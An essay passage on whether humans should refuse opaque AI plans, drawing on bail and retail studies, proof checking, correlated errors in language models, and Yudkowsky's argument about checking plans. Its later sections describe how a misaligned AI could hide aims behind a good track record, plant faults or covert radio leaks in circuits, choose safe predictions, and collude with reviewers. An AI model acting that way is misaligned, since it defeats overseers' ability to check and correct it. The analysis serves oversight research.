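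Algorithms aren't always better than judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges received an algorithm's bail recommendations in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges.

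Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from medicine. Doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they know more. But another study found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder.

Pricing decisions vary in the same way. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that people who overrode an algorithm's prices could reduce profits, especially when the overrides looked from the start as if they would do badly. This suggests a firm could question the doubtful overrides and allow the rest.

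The useful overrides seem to have come mostly from people who knew something that counted against the recommendation. Someone who follows the refusal rule doesn't need such knowledge, because she rejects any plan she can't see a reason for. None of these studies measured whether plans like that are more likely to fail.

### The algorithm that staff could not question

An experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, comes closer to testing the effect of opacity. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, studied staff who decide how many of each product to send to each store. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, staff got recommendations for half the decisions from a weighted average of the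 previous three weeks' sales, and for the other half from a machine-learning model that was much harder to follow. The model used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

Staff accepted more of the recommendations they couldn't trace. When the simple formula recommended something surprising, they often made up an explanation of how it had gone wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Where the two algorithms were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales and revenue. The researchers could compare the two halves of the experiment without knowing what would have happened to any particular shipment if staff had decided otherwise.

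Opacity may not have been the only reason staff were reluctant to question the machine-learning model. They knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, and the researchers think this made staff more willing to trust it. The researchers' explanation rests on interviews with only 14 employees. The model was also good, and if it had been bad, the same reluctance would have lost the company money.

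Even so, the result weakens the case for the refusal rule. If Tapestry had required staff to understand the reasons for every shipment, it would probably have kept the recommendations they handled badly and lost many of those they used well. Partly understanding a recommendation can also lead people to reject it for a bad reason.

### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments in which people lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still did better than the human alternative. In the six experiments of *Algorithm appreciation*, by contrast, laypeople followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The results may differ because people trust algorithms until they see one fail.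 If so, a strange plan is at a disadvantage, because it looks like a failure before anyone has tried it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when there is good reason not to. MITRE's *Failure to Launch* describes an experiment in which 42 people followed a robot guide in a simulated fire emergency. The robot went past obvious exits and got lost, but 37 of the 42 people kept following it.

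American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule decisions to release. Because the tool had changed, the officers' earlier experience with it was a poor reason to trust its new recommendations.

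Assigning a person to catch an algorithm's errors may not help much. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, which is when an override would have done the most good.

People may also follow an algorithm to avoid blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, even though the predictions of risk stayed the same (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Albright thinks judges had less to fear from mistakes because they could point to official advice if a defendant they released committed a crime.

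In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, judges seeking reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct changed little, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards.

If an army officially adopted an AI system, following the system's recommendations could replace following doctrine as a commander's safest excuse for a defeat. She might then accept plans that she has good reason to reject.

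### AI advice in crisis games and headquarters

In the Carnegie Endowment's simulated Taiwan crisis, leaders slowed down to question the AI's advice. They may have been averse to algorithms, or they may have been right to hesitate. Hill and Blair consider the delay harmful, but whether it was depends on how good the advice was, and a simulated crisis has no real outcome by which to judge the advice.

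Officers at the US Army War College trusted an AI plan too much rather than too little. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame in July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because of problems in earlier games, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the very start, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as they could. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." They were slow to change course and nearly lost.

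The officers could understand this plan, so the refusal rule would not have protected them. They had failed to compare it with the resources they had.

In another exercise that month, student strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack and ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the tool had first recommended. But neither they nor the tool mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. People can't add what's missing from a recommendation if they haven't thought of it themselves.

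Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it involves a model from 2024. Newer models may keep better track of resources, but a team might find it even harder to give up a plan with fewer obvious mistakes.

Planners at US Forces Japan used language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in real campaign planning. Denzel (2026), one of the planners, describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* how the models kept producing tidy accounts of what the command was for. Each account favoured one of the command's roles and distorted another. The planners rejected them all and advised the commander to keep three separate roles, each with its own mission. Denzel found the rejected accounts useful because they showed where the commander had to make a choice. He has also seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as if the decision had already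 been made.

It's impossible to tell whether the planners were right, because no organization comparable to US Forces Japan adopted one of the rejected versions. The bail study had a comparison, since other judges had released similar defendants.

### From repeated decisions to a single campaign

The bail study worked because one court made tens of thousands of similar decisions and recorded what happened. The law also gave judges a single goal, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Angelova and colleagues say their method suits settings where the goal is known and well measured, and where chance largely determines who decides each case. A military campaign meets none of these conditions. It has several goals, some of which conflict, and an army doesn't assign generals to wars at random.

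These differences make it harder to argue that a commander should defer to an AI system. The bail algorithm was based on local defendants, and its designers updated it as the population changed. No one has comparable data on military campaigns, and an enemy would adapt to defeat the system in a way that defendants don't adapt to defeat a risk score. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' own knowledge may be more useful in skilled and complex work than in the simple jobs they studied. A commander may know something her system has no record of, such as that the enemy's general has just been replaced.

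But the same differences also make it harder to trust the commander. Bail judges decide the same kind of case repeatedly, and most still did badly when they overrode the algorithm. A commander may have fought in only one war, which she remembers vividly, and she rarely finds out whether the options she rejected would have worked. An enemy can study both her habits and the machine's behavior. The studies therefore give more reason to doubt human overrides than to trust AI plans.

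These studies also measure averages. A court that switched to the algorithm could expect its gains to add up over thousands of cases, even if some decisions went badly wrong. But an army that loses its main force by following one bad plan may have no chance to make up the loss.

Wargames could provide some of the missing evidence, because many teams can play the same battle. Researchers could give every team an AI plan, require a random half to follow it and let the rest override it. Before playing, each team could record whether it understood the plan. The researchers could then check whether the plans that teams didn't understand failed more often when teams had to follow them than when they could override them. The refusal rule is justified only if they did.

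Researchers would need about 390 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 50% and 60%. They could easily run that many with AI players, but they would then have to show that an AI opponent adapts to a plan as a human enemy would.

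## Checking a plan without understanding it

The fourth premise of the argument against refusal is that people can judge well enough whether an opaque plan is reliable without understanding it. This is most clearly true in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that no person can follow.

### Machine-checked proofs

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map to need a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that this map could not contain any of them, so no map needs a fifth colour.

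Nobody could repeat the computer's work by hand, and some mathematicians doubted whether this was a proof. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check it, gave up, and produced a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which also relied on a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished putting the newer proof into a form that could be checked by Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

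After Gonthier's work, people had to trust his definitions of terms such as "map" and the part of Coq that applies the rules, instead of the programs that went through the arrangements. That part of Coq is small enough for experts to examine. Mathematicians still have no short explanation of why four colours are enough, but hardly anyone doubts that they are.

AI systems now produce many hard-to-follow proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. Quartz (2026) reported that the files never used "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

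OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on this error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total.

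Expert readers can't easily fill this gap. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven that seemed relevant and only one with a formal proof.

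The company's own confidence is also a poor substitute. In February 2026 OpenAI had a model attempt ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, and that one it had been confident about was wrong.

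A mathematician with a Lean proof can rely on a result without following the argument. If she has only a plausible document from an AI system that is often right, she is in much the same position as a commander with a plan he can't understand.

A machine-checked proof can outweigh the combined opinion of the experts. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that the hypothesis is widely believed and that hundreds of papers build on it. As with move 37, nearly every expert would have bet against the result. Nobody could check move 37 during the game, but TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that Lean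 confirmed the October results. OpenAI asked outside experts, including the people who proposed the hypothesis, to explain the result. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what someone formally stated. If the formal statement differs from the claim in the paper, the claim can be false even when the proof is correct. For example, a theorem about every plan that meets some condition is automatically true if no plan can meet it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* makes the related point that people still have to assess whether a formally verified result matters and what assumptions it rests on.

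Some plans are close enough to mathematics for this kind of check. Suppose an AI system writes a ten-thousand-line schedule for moving a division overnight. A program could confirm in seconds that no two columns are due at the same bridge at once, that no vehicle runs out of fuel and that every unit arrives by dawn. The staff wouldn't need to know why the AI system sent the fuel trucks by an odd route. But the result holds only if the columns keep to their speeds and the bridges are standing, and an enemy who wants to stop the division will attack the bridges.

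Proving that a plan will beat an opponent is much harder, because the proof has to cover every reply. If the enemy has ten options at each of ten points, there are ten billion possible sequences. A computer can check that many, and the chess endgame database covers far more positions. But nobody can list everything a real enemy might do. The rules of chess define the possible moves, but the defenders of a town can flood a road or bribe an official, and a proof that left out these options would not show that the plan works against them.

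### Testing a plan that nobody can explain

When people can't prove that something will work, they can try it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. A program started with random designs, tested each on a chip made of cells that software can reconnect, and bred new designs from the best. After a few thousand generations, it had a circuit that did the job perfectly with fewer than 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, which an engineer would normally use to time the tones.

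Thompson found that some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. They were presumably influencing their neighbours through some physical effect that chip designers normally try to suppress.

The circuit had passed every test, but it worked reliably only within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. It also did worse when Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip. The tests had shown only that it worked in one part of the chip at the laboratory's temperature. Someone who understood what the circuit depended on could have predicted where it would fail.

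More varied tests can make up for some of this. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at once, at different temperatures, and got one that worked across a much wider range of temperatures. He could do this because he already knew that temperature mattered. A tester who doesn't understand a design has to guess which conditions to vary, and the circuit could have depended on a condition nobody thought to test.

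Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defends testing more strongly. He argues that people can have good reason to trust an AI system if they can run it whenever they like, and that understanding its workings is neither necessary nor sufficient. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. A computer program also gives the same answer to the same input every time, so people can test it far more thoroughly than they could a human adviser.

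Shen writes about systems, but his distinction between estimation and inference is also useful for plans. People can estimate directly how often a system works if they can sample the conditions in which they will use it. Otherwise, they have to infer this from its behaviour in other conditions. The engineers who built AI-designed wireless chips were estimating, but a general has to infer because she can't sample the next war. Shen also grants that understanding a system can help when people can't fully specify what they want from it, and in war they often can't.

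Simulation is a general's best substitute for testing. If a plan wins 300 simulated battles in a row, she can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in the simulation. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the real war differs from the simulation in some way that matters, and that the plan then works only half the time. Its real chance of success is at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This is well above the break-even reliability of 0.53 when failure loses 50 points, but below the 0.94 required when failure loses 1,000.

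Another million simulated wins would not raise the 90%. The general could do better by making the simulation more realistic, or by testing the plan in simulations that other people built on different assumptions.

### Track records

In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give a general account, which they call computational reliabilism, of when people may believe a computer's results without following the computation. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared this to an espresso machine. A good cup is a reason to expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

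Durán and Formanek list four grounds for thinking that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** people check that the program solves its equations correctly, and that the results match the real world closely enough for the purpose. (This is a narrower sense of "verification" than the one used elsewhere here.)
- **Robustness:** quite different models give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with one that represented whole populations linked by travel.
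- **History:** similar simulations have succeeded or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge that the simulation is sound.

They consider expert knowledge weak by itself, and think verification and validation are stronger. Unlike Goldman, they also require people to have reasons to believe these grounds are reliable. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

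In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Anthony Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, accepts this standard for tasks such as identifying enemy vehicles but objects that it does not suit plans. If a system labels a truck as a tank, someone can in principle discover the error and retrain the system. But a plan about an enemy has no correct answer to check it against. A failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a meaningless correlation. Pfaff regards an enemy's intentions as what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call a mystery, which has no objectively correct solution, rather than a puzzle, which has a right answer.

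Pfaff is right that one result is weak evidence of a plan's quality. A poker player can lose a hand she played perfectly, but her winnings over thousands of hands still show whether she plays well. A military system's record could likewise show how well it plans if it contained enough comparable plans. That might be possible for supply runs, which armies carry out constantly, but not for campaigns. Having too few cases is therefore a bigger problem than having no answer key. Even a long record can mislead if the enemy has studied the system, as the attackers of Go programs did.

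He also warns that a good record can create risks. Citing the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, he argues that people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails and gradually lose the skills they would need to correct it. A system that fails more often may be safer because it keeps them alert. This is a good reason to keep training officers to plan without AI, but a weaker reason to reject a plan, since a good record doesn't make a system's plans worse.

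Pfaff would replace reliability with what he calls fit. Commanders would ask whether their people and machines together notice what matters, produce plausible explanations and adapt quickly enough, and ask again after every round of decisions. He compares this to a predator, which doesn't have to catch all the prey it chases, only enough to survive. The comparison works for an army that fights many small actions, but not for a decision that could lose the whole army, because there would be no later round in which to adapt.

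Judging explanations by their plausibility also puts strange plans at a disadvantage. In a longer work, *Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff observes that when nobody can check an AI system's output against reality, people decide whether to trust it almost entirely by how well it matches human experience. He criticises this because it reinforces people's biases. It would also have led the experts at the match in Seoul to veto move 37. But the explanations officers find plausible will usually be ones that match their experience, so his own test may have the same problem.

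### Agreement among AI systems

Hill and Blair would base trust on agreement among several independently developed AI systems. A plan would reach a commander only if it passed two automatic checks, which they call gates and modelled on field artillery.

The first gate is calibration by consensus. Several systems analyse the same problem, and a plan passes if their answers match. Similarly, a gun crew fires only when separate calculations of where to aim agree within a set tolerance. The second gate is calibration by disagreement. When the systems' answers conflict, people investigate why, looking for biases or bad data. Hill and Blair compare this to gunners who expect their first shots to miss and correct their aim based on where the shells land.

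Artillery calculations are easier to check than plans. Two soldiers who calculate where to aim are solving the same equations, which have one right answer, so if their results differ, at least one of them made a mistake. An observer can also see how far a shell fell from its target. When two AI systems recommend different campaigns, both plans may be good or both may be bad, and there are no outcomes yet to judge them by.

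The first gate could also block the plans that make AI systems valuable. If only one system finds the military equivalent of move 37, the others will recommend something else and the plan will fail the consensus check. An army could avoid this by asking the other systems to judge the plan instead of producing their own. It would then need to know how often they would all approve a bad plan.

Suppose three AI systems each wrongly approve 10% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a bad plan only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. Now suppose half of each system's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because all three learned from the same military histories. All three then approve the same 5% of bad plans. If their other mistakes are independent, those add only about 0.01 percentage points, so the total is about 5%, or 50 times the rate when all mistakes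 are independent. Adding more systems with the same blind spot would not bring the rate below 5%.

The commander cares about the share of approved plans that are bad. Suppose half of all proposed plans are bad, and the three systems unanimously approve 70% of the good ones. If the systems make mistakes independently, about 0.14% of the plans they unanimously approve are bad. If they share the blind spot, about 6.7% are bad, which is slightly more than the roughly 6% she can accept when the penalty for failure is 1,000 points.

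Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

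Models from the same company shared more errors, but buying from different companies is not enough to avoid shared errors. More accurate models tended to share more errors even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also had one model mark another's answers. The marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. A headquarters that used one AI system to check another would face the same risk.

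These figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at the same time, so they don't directly measure the blind spot in the worked example. Some of the agreement comes from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which might fool people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes this into account. It studied 700 pairs of models on difficult science questions and found that some pairs shared many wrong answers and others almost none. An army could therefore measure which systems make different mistakes and choose its checkers accordingly.

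A vote among many models can be less accurate than the best of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Hill and Blair's first gate requires agreement, though, which is stricter than a majority. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so few wrong answers would get past the gate if an army sent every disagreement to a human expert. But independent models would give far stronger protection. Even if each were wrong half the time, all 15 would be wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

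Forecasting is closer to planning than a legal quiz is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. All three also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Spiro concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

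The correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always gave probabilities close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. The models are also old. But all three were biased in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove that bias.

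### Separate roles

In Drexler's open agency model, separate AI systems draft, criticise and carry out plans within a fixed budget and schedule, and people choose among the plans. The systems are divided by role, not by ability, so any of them can be as capable as the developers like, but no single system drafts a plan, approves it and reports on how it went.

Critics make some errors easier to catch, such as a plan that needs more fuel than the army has. But critics with the same blind spot as the planner will miss the same problems. One skeptic of the model adds that a system of well-behaved parts can still behave badly as a whole, as a company of decent employees sometimes does.

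Drexler largely concedes that his model is too slow for tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving, where he thinks a single system may do fine. He designed the model for projects like building a factory or developing a drug, which already require many people to coordinate over months. Planning a military campaign in peacetime resembles these projects, while responding to a surprise attack is closer to driving.

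Another objection is that people convey little about what they want by choosing among finished plans. Choosing one of N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing from ten plans conveys at most about 3.3 bits, and even choosing from four billion, more than anyone could read, conveys at most about 32 bits, or four bytes. A plan of a few pages takes up thousands of bytes, so nearly everything in the chosen plan comes from the AI systems.

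One critic suggests giving feedback as the plans develop. Someone who picks the best of 200 finished plans conveys fewer than eight bits of information. If she instead compares two drafts at a time and the system revises its work after each comparison, 100 comparisons convey up to 100 bits.

This is a good argument about steering, but a weaker objection to the model as a safeguard. A single bit is enough to stop a disastrous plan if the person can tell that it is disastrous. With an opaque plan she often can't, and the division of roles gives her only a list of the critics' objections, some of which she may be able to check.

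### Acting in stages

Drexler also recommends acting in small steps, which lets people learn from the plan itself. If success gains 100 points and failure loses 1,000, an opaque plan that works three times in four is worth −175 points on average, while the fallback plan is worth 30.

Suppose the commander can carry out the first stage and then stop. If the plan is bad, the first stage reveals this 90% of the time, and she loses 50 by stopping there. The opaque plan is now worth about 39 on average, slightly more than the fallback. If the first stage reveals only 80% of bad plans, the opaque plan is worth 15, and she should refuse it. The attempt is worthwhile only if the first stage reveals at least 86% of bad plans, assuming it never makes a good plan look bad.

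She also needs to know what to look for. A system can help by predicting, before the operation starts, what should happen at each stage. The commander can check whether the enemy has moved its reserves north by noon without understanding why this matters. Suppose such a prediction comes true 90% of the time if the plan is good and 30% if it is bad. One correct prediction raises her confidence in the plan from 75% to 90%. A second raises it to about 96%, above the threshold of 94%.

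This works only if the predictions are risky. A prediction that would come true anyway, such as that the sun will rise, gives her no evidence about the plan, and a system aiming to get its plan carried out might choose predictions of that sort. The two predictions must also provide separate evidence. If both depend on the same radio intercept, the second adds little.

Pfaff imagines a similar process. An AI system notices that a group of enemy armoured vehicles is spread out in an unusual way. Soldiers suspect the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other. The soldiers can test these explanations without understanding how the system noticed the unusual formation.

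Many of the boldest plans can't be carried out in stages. Once Grant had marched away from his supply lines at Vicksburg, he could not easily turn back, and a cautious first step would have warned the defenders. The results of an early stage can also be misleading. Move 37 looked like a mistake for a long time, and a supervisor who reviewed the game ten moves later might have concluded that AlphaGo's plan was failing.

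### Which plans people can verify

People can verify a plan without understanding it if they can write down everything it has to achieve and the setting follows known rules. Schedules, computer programs and engineering designs often come close to meeting these conditions, although someone still has to check the assumptions.

People can also verify a plan by trying it repeatedly in the conditions where they will use it. This works for wireless chips, many medical treatments, small financial trades and routine supply runs. If they have only one attempt, they can still learn a lot when they can stop partway with bearable losses.

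A surprise offensive that commits the whole army meets none of these conditions. Nobody can list the enemy's options or rehearse against the actual enemy, and by the time the results come in it is too late to stop. The commander can still combine simulations, the system's record and assessments from several other systems, but these are likely to share some mistakes and will give her only a rough estimate.

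A rough estimate may be good enough when little is at stake. If she can tell only that a plan's chance of success is between 60% and 90%, she has enough evidence to act when the break-even reliability is 53%, but not when it is 94%. The fourth premise therefore holds for many opaque plans, including some military ones, but it is weakest for the decisive gambles that make the argument against refusal seem most urgent.

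## Hidden aims and the loss of human control

The strongest case for refusing opaque plans is that a misaligned system may have a reason to hide what its plan will do. Simulations, track records and trial runs work best when a plan's flaws are accidental. An ordinary fault shows up at a fairly steady rate, so a long record will usually reveal it. But a system with a hidden aim could make excellent plans for years, until people trusted it with a plan that served that aim.

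Suppose a general thinks there is a 10% chance that her planning system is incompetent, so that its plans work 80% of the time instead of 99%. If its next 50 plans all work, that chance falls below three in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is competent but misaligned, and that it would behave well in small operations whatever its aims. After 50 good plans, the chance that it is misaligned is still 10%. Even if misalignment showed in 2% of a misaligned system's plans, 50 plans with no sign of it would lower the chance only to about 4%.

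The 10% is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real figure. *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point without numbers. A system that understands its own situation can deceive people by choosing what it shows them, so they can't learn its aims by watching how it behaves. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

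### Yudkowsky's argument about checking

Yudkowsky expects that a misaligned AI system much more capable than people would kill everyone, and that several groups will soon be able to build one. He thinks the only way to prevent this is a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building such a system. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI.

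Point 30 of the MIRI essay argues that people could not check an AI system's plan for a pivotal act before carrying it out. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People can't carry out a pivotal act today, so a plan for one must use something that the AI system knows and they don't.
2. At the very least, the system knows that a certain series of actions leads to the result people want.
3. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything those actions will do.
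4. So they can't make sure that the plan is safe before they act on it.

Yudkowsky supports this by arguing that nobody could promise to see through every plan made by an equally clever person who was trying to fool them. He says that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI system's plans, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field.

The argument's weakest step is assuming that people can't find out what they don't already know. The commander in Simpson's tank example doesn't know that the town is almost empty of enemy infantry, but if the system tells her, she can send scouts to look. The argument also sets too high a standard by requiring people to foresee everything a plan will do, which nobody can do even for their own plans. A checker only has to rule out disastrous results, which is easier for some plans than for others.

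The comparison with a clever liar is harder to answer. Auditors sometimes approve the accounts of fraudulent companies, even though the fraudsters are no cleverer than the auditors and have to show them their records. If the fraudsters were much cleverer, a clean audit would be even weaker evidence of honesty.

### Checking and inventing

The blogger thezvi, in *On AGI Ruin*, agrees with most of the essay but doubts that people are always unable to see what a plan would do. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If an AI system far better at mathematics than Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, occasionally cheated on a step of a proof, Tao could still catch the cheating by reading the proof. For many practical problems, people can likewise see what a proposed solution would do even though they would never have thought of it.

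This seems too optimistic about reading, since some experts found OpenAI's recent manuscripts unintelligible. It better describes proofs that a computer can check, and plans like AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, which are hard to find but easy to explain.

thezvi concedes that checking may be no easier than inventing in some fields, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules. He therefore restates point 30 more narrowly. People can check some plans that they could never have invented, and the question is whether any combination of these adds up to a pivotal act. He thinks it plausible that none does, but he isn't convinced. People have searched and found nothing, but he points out that they may share blind spots, and that anyone who found a good answer might keep it secret.

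Most decisions about AI plans don't need to meet Yudkowsky's standard. A general, for example, may be able to win a campaign with many smaller plans that her staff can check. His argument applies to her only to the extent that her best plan relies on facts she cannot confirm.

People could also limit themselves to kinds of plan that leave little room for deceit. A clever system could still disguise a plan as one of a safe kind, and people would then be relying on their own confidence that they can't be fooled. They can reduce this risk by choosing the safe kinds before they see any plans. In peacetime, for example, an army could decide to accept opaque circuit designs that pass a specified proof, but never an opaque plan that changes who can give orders. The AI system would have no part in that decision. Experts with months to look for loopholes are also harder to fool than a commander with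 an hour, although there is rarely that much time during a war.

A more extreme worry is that reading a plan is itself dangerous. thezvi is very confident that a much smarter system could get people to do what it wanted by having them read its text. He thinks it unwise to explain why, so readers cannot assess the claim.

### A circuit and a political strategy

An AI system could design a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another in a way no engineer can follow. If the system hid a wrong answer for just one of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of numbers, a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it. Even accidental faults can escape testing. Intel's 1993 Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion random divisions, and Intel discovered the fault only after it had begun selling the chip.

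A machine-checked proof covers every pair of numbers, so it rules out wrong answers, whether accidental or deliberate. Engineers can write the specification themselves because they know what division is. The proof is equally good whatever the system's aims were, and persuasion and intimidation have no effect on the program that checks it.

A malicious designer could still deceive the engineers, because the proof shows only that the circuit divides correctly. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit relied on physical effects that its wiring diagram did not show, and the designer could use such effects to leak the numbers as faint radio signals. The engineers could reduce this risk by proving only the logic and then laying out the chip with their own software.

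Yudkowsky could accept all this and reply that a better way to divide won't save the world. That reply defends point 30 but not the refusal rule, which forbids the circuit and every other design that people can verify but can't explain.

A political strategy is much harder to check. Suppose the system advises a president on how to get a rival country to withdraw its troops from a disputed border. It tells her to postpone a naval exercise, invite a particular minister to a conference, publish an old map and replace her ambassador. Each step is legal and mild, but the strategy's success and its other effects depend on how thousands of people react, and nobody can write rules for those reactions as they can for division.

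The MIRI essay compares strategies like this to an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. Someone could study the complete design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody had discovered. Yudkowsky thinks we understand human minds so poorly that a superhuman system could exploit them in ways just as mysterious to us. He gives optical illusions and hypnosis as examples of how strangely minds can behave. These examples show that people have weaknesses, but not that they have undiscovered weaknesses that would let a system control a government.

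The strategy can also affect the people who are supposed to check it. If the new ambassador relies on the same AI system to write his reports, the president will learn about any problems through the system that caused them. Other AI systems could review the strategy, but the MIRI essay warns that sufficiently advanced ones might cooperate with the planner instead of exposing it.

The president can still refuse any step that gives the system more access or removes an official who supervises it, and she can prefer steps she can reverse. These precautions limit the damage one step can do, but they are less useful against steps that cause harm only in combination.

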